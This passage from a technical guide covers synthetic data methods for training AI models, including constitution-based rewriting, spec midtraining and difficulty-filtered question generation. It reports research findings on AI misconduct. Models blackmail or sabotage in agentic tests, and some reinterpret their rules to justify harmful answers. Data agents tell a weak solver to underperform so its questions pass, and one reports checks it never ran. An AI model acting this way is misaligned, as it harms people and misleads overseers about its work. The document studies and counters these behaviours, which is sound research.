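For the second stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a model label which of two replies was less harmful. The prompt contained the conversation, a principle and the two replies as options A and B. They took the model's probabilities for the two letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the model gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label would be 0.75 in favour of A.

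The reward model can learn from this "soft" label by minimising

−p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A),

which is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = p. A label of 0.75 therefore asks for a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, between the two scores. A "hard" label of 1 has no such target, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were a fair guide to how often it was right.

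Asking the judge to reason in writing first made it more accurate but also pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target gap at about 0.4. Without this limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses. Too much training also led some models to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help, as did using 16 principles for the labels instead of one.

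In the shop example, a label near 0.5 is worth checking. One reply gives the customer the money and the other does not, so if a judge rates them equally good, it may have missed a clause, or the policy may have a gap.

Some systems make preference pairs without a judge. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained models to adopt personas such as "sarcastic" or "loving". A larger teacher model, with the persona's constitution in its prompt, wrote the preferred reply to each request, and the student model wrote the rejected reply without the constitution. This works when the student rarely shows the desired behaviour without the constitution. It would fail on many refund cases, because an ordinary assistant would probably approve the return of a faulty kettle even without the policy, and the pair would then label a correct reply as the worse one. An agent using this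 method should discard pairs in which both replies reach the same outcome, unless the aim is to teach the teacher's style.

### Categories and rubrics

A judge can also assign a text to a category in the policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models trained to label text under a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write such a policy with custom categories, definitions and thresholds. The shop could ask for one of three labels: "compliant", "breaks a rule" or "not about refunds".

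When OpenAI released the models in October 2025, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reported that the larger one scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal multi-policy benchmark, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. A judge of this kind is therefore useful for labelling a new dataset quickly, but a classifier trained only on its labels will probably learn some of the judge's mistakes.

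Labels can also come from the plan. If an agent asks the teacher for a dialogue that breaks the software rule, it knows the intended label before the teacher writes the dialogue. Teachers sometimes write something other than what the agent asked for, so a judge should label the finished dialogue without seeing the intended label. The agent can then examine the items where the two labels differ.

A rubric suits replies that can be good or bad in several ways. To evaluate their models, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model first mark each reply as safe or unsafe, then grade only the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal got 1, general safety education got 2, partial help or a suitable alternative got 3, and a full, detailed answer got 4.

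In reinforcement learning, they scored safety (s) and helpfulness (h) from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two scores to get the reward, r = h × s. Suppose the shop uses the same formula, with s measuring compliance with the refund policy. A friendly reply that wrongly refunds the photo editor might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. Averaging the scores would give it 0.5. A correct but curt refusal with h = 0.25 and s = 1 would get 0.25, and a correct refusal that explains the rule would get more. The formula therefore rewards the student for refusing helpfully, as long as the helpfulness judge does not mark down every refusal.

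### Rewriting a finished conversation

A model can also complete a whole conversation, after which a fresh copy of the model rewrites the reply with the relevant clause in view. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in three fictional tests, in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

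Training on good behaviour in similar situations, the obvious remedy, cut the misconduct rate only to 15%. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. A judge kept only the transcripts in which the agent did not do so, leaving about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (pieces of words). Filtering instead with the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even less well, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

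The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote its replies, and removed those instructions before training. They tried separate instructions about honesty, transparency, accepted norms, uncertainty, leaving important decisions to people, and objecting openly to unjust rules. The best version combined these themes, and training on the resulting replies lowered the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

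The agent behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but its explanations differed. In a sample written without added instructions, an agent that assessed damage to boats spent most of its reply on a rival system's safety failures and briefly ruled out sabotage. In a sample written with the combined text, an agent worked through its obligations, called the proposed data change falsification, and decided to raise its objections through proper channels. The student can learn much more about why the agent refused from the second kind of reply.

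In another variant, the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before very well-behaved replies during training, which also made the data more effective. Presumably the student learned to behave well even when its prompt encouraged the opposite. An agent can therefore replace the system prompt used to write a reply with a different one for training, although deleting it is the simplest option.

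### The "difficult advice" dataset

The researchers' most efficient dataset was less like the tests. In it, a user faces a dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives advice. They built it in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
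3. Have Claude draft the system prompt and the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite that draft, with written guidance on quality.
5. Generate a reply with an added system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to match it as closely as possible.

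According to the appendix, Claude was first given the constitution and a short summary of the problem, which was that the model was willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. Claude listed relevant principles, then several types of prompt for each principle, and then a scenario for each type. Before rewriting a prompt in step 4, Claude also saw a trial reply to it, which could reveal faults in the prompt. For example, if a system prompt falsely claimed that the assistant had access to a file, the reply would often reject the premise.

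The guidance for step 4 lists other habits to avoid. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and users introduced themselves by name, wrote tidy paragraphs and gave more background than real people do. For the shop, a first draft might have a customer state the product, date, receipt and condition in order. The rewritten message might say only "hi can i return this, its too complicated". The right reply would then be a question instead of a decision. An agent that rewrites prompts for realism must therefore check that the case still belongs in the same cell of the plan.

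A randomly chosen conversation shows the intended result. A security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to choose a threshold and says that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. It suggests speeding up approvals and setting limits according to the severity of each action.

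The table gives the misconduct rates for Claude Sonnet 4 after each kind of training.

| Training data | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behaviour | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, replies written under the best added instructions | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
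| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as a test-like dataset about 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did better on a broader alignment assessment. Removing the prompt rewrite changed the result by no more than the margin of error. Removing the final rewrite eliminated nearly all the benefit, leaving the rate at 19%, compared with 22% originally.

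It is less clear why the final rewrite matters so much. In step 5 the model already had part of the constitution in its prompt, so seeing the text once was evidently not enough. Step 6 shows the model the relevant section and also has it write a second draft, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test a second draft without the constitution. Prompting and removing had worked well on the test-like scenarios, so the results do not show that it is generally weak. Perhaps a student can copy good conduct directly from situations that resemble the test, whereas advice to someone else helps only if the reply explains the principle fully. The shop could easily test the alternatives by training on three versions of the same 200 cases: first drafts, ordinary second drafts, and second drafts written with the rules in view.

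### How far the result carries

Claude Sonnet 4 was both the teacher and the student in these experiments, and it may have learned more easily from its own style of writing. Kutasov and colleagues chose it as the teacher over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. They think newer models could combine the drafting and rewriting steps. They describe no human check of the finished replies, although someone evidently read enough of the prompts to list their faults.

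Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, reused the recipe with Claude Opus 5 as writer, reviser and scorer. They set the minimum scores after reading a pilot sample by hand. Advice conversations needed at least 9 out of 10 for agreement with the constitution and 8 for realism. Of the 4,000 scenarios, 1,960 became usable records. Claude refused to draft about a tenth of the prompts, and filters removed many others, for example because they named a real AI product. In a survey of the system prompts, they found that a third began with "Deployment context:" because of a phrase in the template. They reworded the template and removed most of the repeats.

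The researchers used the data to train small add-on components for models from four open families. These reduced misaligned behaviour in most tests and almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in simulated workplaces. To check whether any synthetic text would have the same effect, the researchers used nearly the same process to make a second dataset from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethics. The benefit remained after they subtracted the effect of that dataset, so the content of the constitution seems to matter. The results support using the recipe on other developers' models, but they are weaker evidence about the advice conversations, since fictional stories made up almost nine-tenths of the text. Claude models also graded the results. The add-ons raised the main test model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10–18 percentage points.

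The tests cover a narrow range of behaviour too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of cases. Those models also received many other changes. Anthropic still found concerning behaviour in later simulations of different workplaces.

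All these methods depend on a teacher that understands the policy. Jin, Wu and colleagues point out in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that there has been little study of deliberative alignment in open models, which typically reason less well than OpenAI's. A fairly small model can understand three refund rules, but it may not understand a constitution full of competing principles. Rewriting cannot correct a misunderstanding that the writer and the reviser share. If both treat the receipt rule as overriding the software rule, the final rewrite will turn the few correct refusals into refunds.

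## Whether to teach by example, by reason or by document

A set of correct examples usually fits more than one rule. Suppose the shop's dataset contains many correct refusals to refund opened software. The student could learn that the shop refuses because the customer may already have used the activation code, or because nobody will buy an opened box. Every refusal fits both explanations, and they lead to different decisions only when a customer has opened the box but left the code sealed inside. In that case, the first explanation supports a refund and the second does not.

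Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to train Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The researchers wrote examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples fitted both the intended rule, "ask when the request is unclear", and a simpler one, "always ask".

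Contrast pairs rule out some of the wrong lessons, but no dataset covers every situation. The teacher can also put the reason for a decision into the reply, as in the "difficult advice" conversations. A third option is to teach the policy and its reasons through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) before training the student on any examples.

### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested teaching by document in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They took a model that had finished its initial, general training, trained it on model-written documents that discuss its spec, and then fine-tuned it on example conversations. The document stage is called "midtraining" because it comes between the general training and the fine-tuning.

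In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data were chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these tastes might value affordable things, or American things, or might just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect without the cheese chats.

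The wording of the documents matters too. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because including both in the same text was not enough.

The cheese result has held up only partly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents change what a model learns from the examples, or whether each simply adds its own effect. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the test is whether

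T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

is greater than zero. Six models and two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be told apart from zero. In three of the models, the pro-American documents worked better without the cheese chats than with them. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the inconsistency may be noise, but the effect does not look dependable in models of this size.

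### A harder test

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent reads in its messages that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-turn conversations with no tools, so the tests were well outside the training distribution.

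For comparison, the researchers skipped the documents and fine-tuned the same models on conversations in which the assistant reasons in writing before replying as the spec requires. This baseline copies the supervised stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

Baines and colleagues later reran the tests on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives the share of harmful actions in both sets of measurements.

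| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions, which took harmful actions 6% and 11% of the time, so this result is much better supported than the one about cheese.

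Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. This could be useful to developers who prefer not to train a model's reasoning directly, because they want to read that reasoning later for signs of misconduct.

The advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Training on the documents before fine-tuning gave similar results with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of example. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning eventually worked as well without the documents as with them. Both rates were close to zero by then, so a harder test might still show a difference.

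### Rules, reasons and sub-rules

Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a spec. They wrote three versions with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained at length the reasons for each rule. The third split each rule into many sub-rules and was as long as the second, so length alone could not explain a difference between those two. All three versions had the same amount of training data.

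Reasons and sub-rules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the rules alone. They differed more in their effect on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to excuse harm. The Decoder describes a model that treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action one of its rules was meant to prevent. With rules alone, the rate of policy misuse was 20% on Qwen2.5-32B and 6% on Qwen3-32B. Sub-rules lowered it to 12% and 2%, and reasons lowered it to 2% and 0%. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

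A later study found almost no benefit from giving reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that shared the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one started from a rule to favour America and derived the other four from it. The training combined documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning. Unlike Li and colleagues, the researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as maths problems.

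Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After 60 steps it did so for 82%, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution, but after 120 steps there was little difference. The type of constitution hardly mattered. In 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". This was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training. These arguments are another example of policy misuse, which the constitution with reasons did not prevent.

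The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues explained each rule at length, whereas Khursheed and colleagues gave a rather remote reason, that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason is unlikely to help a model decide whether a shiv counts as a weapon. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. Most likely, a good explanation helps a model interpret a rule in a new situation but does little to stop the model from breaking the rule once later training rewards doing so.

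### Documents and stories at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents because these might change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They suspected that a model in a blackmail test responds to the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, and behaves like the AIs in science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

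Their agent, Claude, listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype with the constitution in its prompt, and a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote each one. The instructions were to use a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and not to invent facts about it. Any quotation from Claude had to be consistent with the constitution, because the student model might otherwise learn bad behaviour from it. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a pupil might in a school report.

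Kutasov and colleagues compared formats by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

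Kutasov and colleagues also added fictional stories, which can explain why a character acts as it does. About 12,000 of them portrayed good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail. Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advice conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, but this does not show that advice works better than documents, because the figure averages three tests and comes from a model that had already been through its full safety training. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

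OpenAI had less success with stories and similar texts. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, including news articles, film plots and science fiction, in which an AI chooses to behave well. They trained another copy on documents in which the AI behaves badly. After reasoning training, the two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. They showed no consistent difference on more realistic chat and agent tests, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on one benchmark. The documents did not teach a particular spec, and the researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The result therefore casts more doubt on training with stories about well-behaved AI in general than on the method of Li and colleagues.

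### Reciting a policy without acting on it

A model can learn to describe a policy correctly and still not follow it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this, and their results were somewhat reassuring. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

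Google DeepMind's first document-trained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team spent weeks on versions that failed, often because the model lost other abilities. The final documents helped on most tests, while example conversations helped on every alignment test.

The clearest demonstration comes from Baines and colleagues, who invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter ranks the crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had, whereas a clerk who cared only about profit would pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favour the same crew. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the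 researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two models were almost indistinguishable and endorsed the charter about equally often.

The same experiment tested whether documents can teach a rule that no example demonstrates. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two. The models followed the five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, adding the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described those clauses without working through any cases.

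Contradictory examples also weakened the result on harmful agents. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples for Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% without the documents. When they reversed 20%, the rate with the documents was 67%, the same as before either stage of training, although models trained without the documents still did worse.

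Training on documents seems to be better at adding an association to a model than at breaking one it already has. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave much more widely, but a line in the training prompt that permits the cheating can prevent this. The paper tested whether training on 56,000 documents with a similar message would do the same. The trained models described reward hacking positively, even when challenged, but once they learned to cheat, they became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. When the documents instead tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a link the model did not already have, the cheating models did adopt those stances.

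### What the policy's author should write

Anyone writing a policy for a data agent should put the real reason beside each rule. This takes only a sentence, and the evidence shows anything from no effect to a large benefit. The shop's second rule might become "We give no refunds on opened software, because the customer may already have used the activation code." The agent can then have the teacher include that reason in its refusals.

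A policy writer should choose the reason for a rule as carefully as the rule itself, because the student may extend the reason to cases the rule does not mention. A shop that gives the activation code as its reason should expect its assistant to respond sympathetically to a customer whose code is still sealed. To refuse that customer too, the shop needs a different reason or an explicit sub-rule. Google DeepMind suspects, but did not separately test, that a policy also works better when it explains how to weigh its principles against each other and when to set one aside. Given only a list of traits, its teacher model forced them into conversations where they did not belong.

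Reasons do not remove the need for examples of every clause or make up for a dataset that contradicts itself. In a set of 2,000 refund examples, a teacher model that misreads one clause could easily produce 40 contradictory examples, or 2% of the set.

The shop has little use for explanatory documents. Its policy is three sentences long, and it would probably start from a model that can already chat, which Google DeepMind found to be an awkward starting point for this kind of training. Such documents suit a developer that has a long constitution and controls the earlier stages of training. Google DeepMind advises the agent to decide, before writing each document, which trait it is about, what the model does in it, and how the reader learns why the model does it.

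## How an agent tests and rewrites its own examples

An example can be correct and still teach the student nothing, because the student may already handle that kind of case well. An agent can check this before training by giving the student the task and scoring the result. Kulikov and colleagues at Meta built Autodata around such tests, in a paper published in June 2026 and revised in July. Their experiments use a version called Agentic Self-Instruct, in which an agent keeps replacing a task until it finds one that the student struggles with and a stronger model does not.

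### The loop

An orchestrator agent directs the other models. A challenger writes each task, a weak solver and a strong solver attempt it, and a judge scores their answers. The weak solver is the model that will later be trained on the data. In the first experiment, the weak solver was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the strong solver was a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family. Kimi-K2.6, a model from a different developer, served as the orchestrator, challenger, and judge.

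The tasks were research questions based on computer science papers. Each round has five steps:

1. The challenger reads a paper and writes a question, some background for the solvers, a reference answer and a rubric.
2. A checker rejects the question if the background gives away the answer, if the question tests memory instead of reasoning, or if the rubric is faulty.
3. The weak solver answers three times, with only the question and the background to go on, and the judge scores each answer against the rubric.
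4. If the weak solver's average is low enough, the strong solver also answers three times. Leaving it until this point saves computing.
5. The orchestrator accepts the question or tells the challenger what went wrong. The challenger then has to write a new question from a different angle, because rewording the old one is not allowed.

The loop accepts a question only if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.20. A low score from the weak solver leaves the student room to improve, and a high score from the strong solver is evidence that the question has an answer that earns credit under the rubric. The first two conditions guarantee a gap of more than 0.15, so the third matters only when the weak solver scores between 0.45 and 0.5.

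The orchestrator's instructions in the paper's appendix set looser limits. They allow a weak average of up to 0.65 and a strong average as low as 0.60, so some accepted questions may have been easier than the stated rule permits.

### One question's path through the loop

Suppose the source is an invented paper about a spam filter that retrains every night on the messages that reached users that day and on which ones they marked as spam. The filter improves for two weeks, then starts to miss kinds of spam that it used to catch. Once it blocks a kind of spam completely, no examples reach users, so none enter the training data and the filter gradually becomes worse at detecting it.

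The challenger's first question is why it helps to retrain a spam filter often. The weak solver's answer, that spammers keep changing their tactics, would apply to any spam filter, and it scores 0.72. The orchestrator rejects the question as too easy without running the strong solver.

Next, the challenger writes a question about how many days will pass before the filter starts to miss old kinds of spam. The weak solver scores 0.20 and the strong solver 0.35, because neither can work out the number without the paper's data. The orchestrator rejects this question too.

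The third question describes the nightly routine and asks how well the filter will do over the next month if spammers change nothing. The weak solver predicts steady improvement and scores 0.40. The strong solver works out that the filter's success will remove old spam from its training data, and scores 0.78. The gap is 0.38, so the orchestrator accepts the question.

Real questions often took more attempts. In an April blog post about an earlier version of the system, Kulikov and colleagues show an agent whose first five questions failed. On the sixth, the weak solver scored 0.48 and the strong solver scored 0.93.

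### How much the loop changed

Kulikov and colleagues compared the loop with ordinary prompting, in which the model reasons about the source and writes each question once. They made the comparison in computer science and later in law, where the loop worked somewhat differently.

| | Computer science, ordinary prompting | Computer science, loop | Law, ordinary prompting | Law, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
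| Weak solver's average | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Average rounds per accepted question | 1 | 6.59 | 1 | 4.98 |

In computer science, ordinary prompting produced questions that the weak and strong solvers answered about equally well. The agent's early attempts in the loop had the same weakness. Of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the weak solver, and 13% because even the strong solver could not answer reliably. First attempts tended to ask for a general summary of the paper, while later ones asked about particular steps in an algorithm or trade-offs in its design.

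Part of the wider gap could be luck, since the loop keeps questions on which the weaker model happened to score low in three attempts. But luck seems to have mattered little, because the untrained 4B model averaged only 0.366 on fresh attempts at 100 of the loop's questions held out for testing.

The researchers then trained the 4B model by reinforcement learning on 1,300 questions from each method. On the held-back questions from the loop, its score rose from 0.366 to 0.500 after training on ordinary questions and to 0.632 after training on the loop's questions. On the easier test made by ordinary prompting, it scored 0.727 after training on ordinary questions and 0.774 after training on the loop's. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and graded the answers in both training and testing, so any bias it had as a judge would affect all of these scores.

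Both methods had the same number of examples in the comparison, but the loop used far more computing to make each one. It processed over 10,000 papers and accepted 2,800 questions. A large solver gap doesn't guarantee that a question is sound in other ways, and a final quality check removed more than half of the accepted questions for faults such as malformed rubrics or too little background.

When a strong solver fails, the task itself may also be at fault. In *WorkFactory*, Dai (2026) used trial runs to find professional tasks with missing or inconsistent information, and then repaired them. Planning and repair together reduced the number of defects and improved the models trained on the results.

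### Why a difficult question may teach nothing

In law, ordinary prompting failed in the opposite way. The questions came from court opinions and other public documents. One model extracted the legal principle, and another invented a client whose problem depended on it. For example, a ruling that an anonymous tip does not by itself justify a police stop could become a question from a driver stopped after such a tip. The weak solver averaged 0.159 on these questions and scored zero on at least four of its five attempts at many of them. Most of the questions would easily have passed the rule used for computer science.

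They were still poor training data because of how the student learns. Kulikov and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. The judge gives answer i a score rᵢ, and training makes that answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average score for the question and s is the standard deviation. If every answer scores zero, none is better than average, so the model has nothing to learn from. The same is true if every answer is perfect.

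If answers are either right or wrong and the student is right 2% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so most of the computing used on that question is wasted. If the student is right 30% of the time, the chance falls to 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A question is learnable when the student succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so making questions harder helps only while the student still sometimes succeeds.

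For law, the researchers therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that reads the results of five attempts by the weaker model, the student, and three by the stronger one. The judge considers whether the scores vary and why the student fails. More attempts may produce a good answer if the student applies a rule inconsistently, but not if it lacks knowledge of the statute. The judge then accepts the question or suggests a specific change.

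The easiest way to raise a weak solver's score is to make the rubric more lenient. The judge has instructions to watch for this "gaming" in the form of fewer criteria, lower weights and vaguer wording. The average rubric shrank only slightly, from 18.6 criteria to 17.3. The standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on a question rose from 7.93 to 12.63 points out of 100, even though the gap between the solvers narrowed.

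The researchers trained the 4B model on 2,800 questions from each method and tested it on PRBench-Legal, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts. With GPT-5 as the grader, the model scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on ordinary questions and 0.441 after training on the loop's questions. The untrained 397B model scored 0.404. Kimi-K2.6 graded the same answers and ranked the four models in the same order.

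A small model can evidently improve a lot from training on well-chosen examples. The large model, a hundred times its size, had no such training, so the comparison does not show that the small model has more legal knowledge. The agents' instructions also described the kind of question in PRBench and gave both models' typical scores on it. PRBench was therefore not a fully held-out evaluation, even if none of its questions entered the training set.

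A question can also stop being learnable as the student improves. *SENTINEL* (2026) tracked tasks that an agent had generated from a banking assistant's weaknesses. By training step 45, the assistant had mastered 22 tasks and had never solved 10, while 46 remained at the edge of its ability. An agent that selects examples by difficulty may therefore need to retest them during a long training run.

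Supervised fine-tuning is less sensitive to this problem because the student can learn from a finished reply to a case it would never have answered correctly by itself. The student's own attempts don't need to vary, though examples it already gets right are still of limited use.

### Rewriting the agent's instructions

Each rejection in the loop improves only the next question. For the computer science task, Kulikov and colleagues added an outer loop that improves the agent's own instructions. It keeps a collection of versions of the instructions and chooses one to modify with probability proportional to exp(score/0.1), so a version with a pass rate of 80% is about six times as likely to be chosen as one with 62%.

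A model reads transcripts of the chosen version at work and diagnoses its recurring failures. A coding agent then edits the instructions. The program tests the old and new versions on a separate set of papers and keeps the new one only if it scores higher. The outer loop kept 126 of 233 attempted changes and raised the share of questions that passed from 62.1% to 79.6%.

It arrived at four main changes:

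- The challenger had to ask itself whether a solver could answer without reading the paper. If so, the question was too easy.
- The background could describe the problem but never the paper's solution.
- Rubrics could no longer subtract points for errors, and no criterion could have a weight above 7.
- Rubrics had to follow a strict format with weights written as whole numbers.

The third change reversed the researchers' own advice to include three to five criteria that penalise errors. These criteria misfired and lowered the strong solver's scores without separating the two solvers any better. The fourth change fixed a fault that could make the evaluation fail when a weight was written as the text "+8" instead of the number 8. Some of the increase in the pass rate therefore came from fewer software errors rather than better questions.

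The final rate is also probably a little too high, because the researchers measured it on the same kind of validation papers used to choose which changes to keep. They also used the looser acceptance limits. The April blog post reported 12.8% and 42.4% for an outer loop with the same number of attempts and accepted changes, so the rates seem to depend heavily on test conditions. The experiment measured how many questions passed, but not whether a student would learn more from them.

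### Agents that cheat and tests that mislead

An agent that has to produce a performance gap between a weak solver and a stronger one can cheat. Kulikov and colleagues caught agents changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. The solver would then fail questions it could have answered, and the loop would accept those questions even though the solver had nothing to learn from them.

In response, the researchers made the agent follow a stricter sequence of steps, though they hope to give it more freedom once they have stronger safeguards. In a third experiment, on maths and science problems, the agent had to run every test through a single evaluation program. Its instructions forbade it to start solvers itself or guess their answers. A shop could take the same precaution by using a program outside the agent's control to send each customer's message to the student with the same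 system prompt and log the replies.

Agents can also report work they have not done. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds tasks for finance, law and other professions. They had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, redo each of the 81 model steps used to build one finance task. The smaller model's output was usable without changes at 27 steps, compared with 57 in the original run. It sometimes reported checks it had not completed, and it approved a task after explaining away a conflict it had noticed. It was good at solving such tasks, so skill at answering questions is a poor guide to whether a model can be trusted to check them.

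Even an honest agent can write a poor question that satisfies the acceptance rule. Kulikov and colleagues found that some questions and rubrics depended on specific experimental figures from a paper instead of testing reasoning that applies elsewhere. The outer loop requires questions that need the paper, which could easily make this problem worse.

The loop also accepts questions one at a time and never examines the dataset as a whole, so it could approve 1,300 good questions that all exercise the same few skills. The researchers suggest generating a batch, analysing it and using the results to guide the next one. For the refund data, the agent could start by counting how many accepted examples fall in each cell of the plan.

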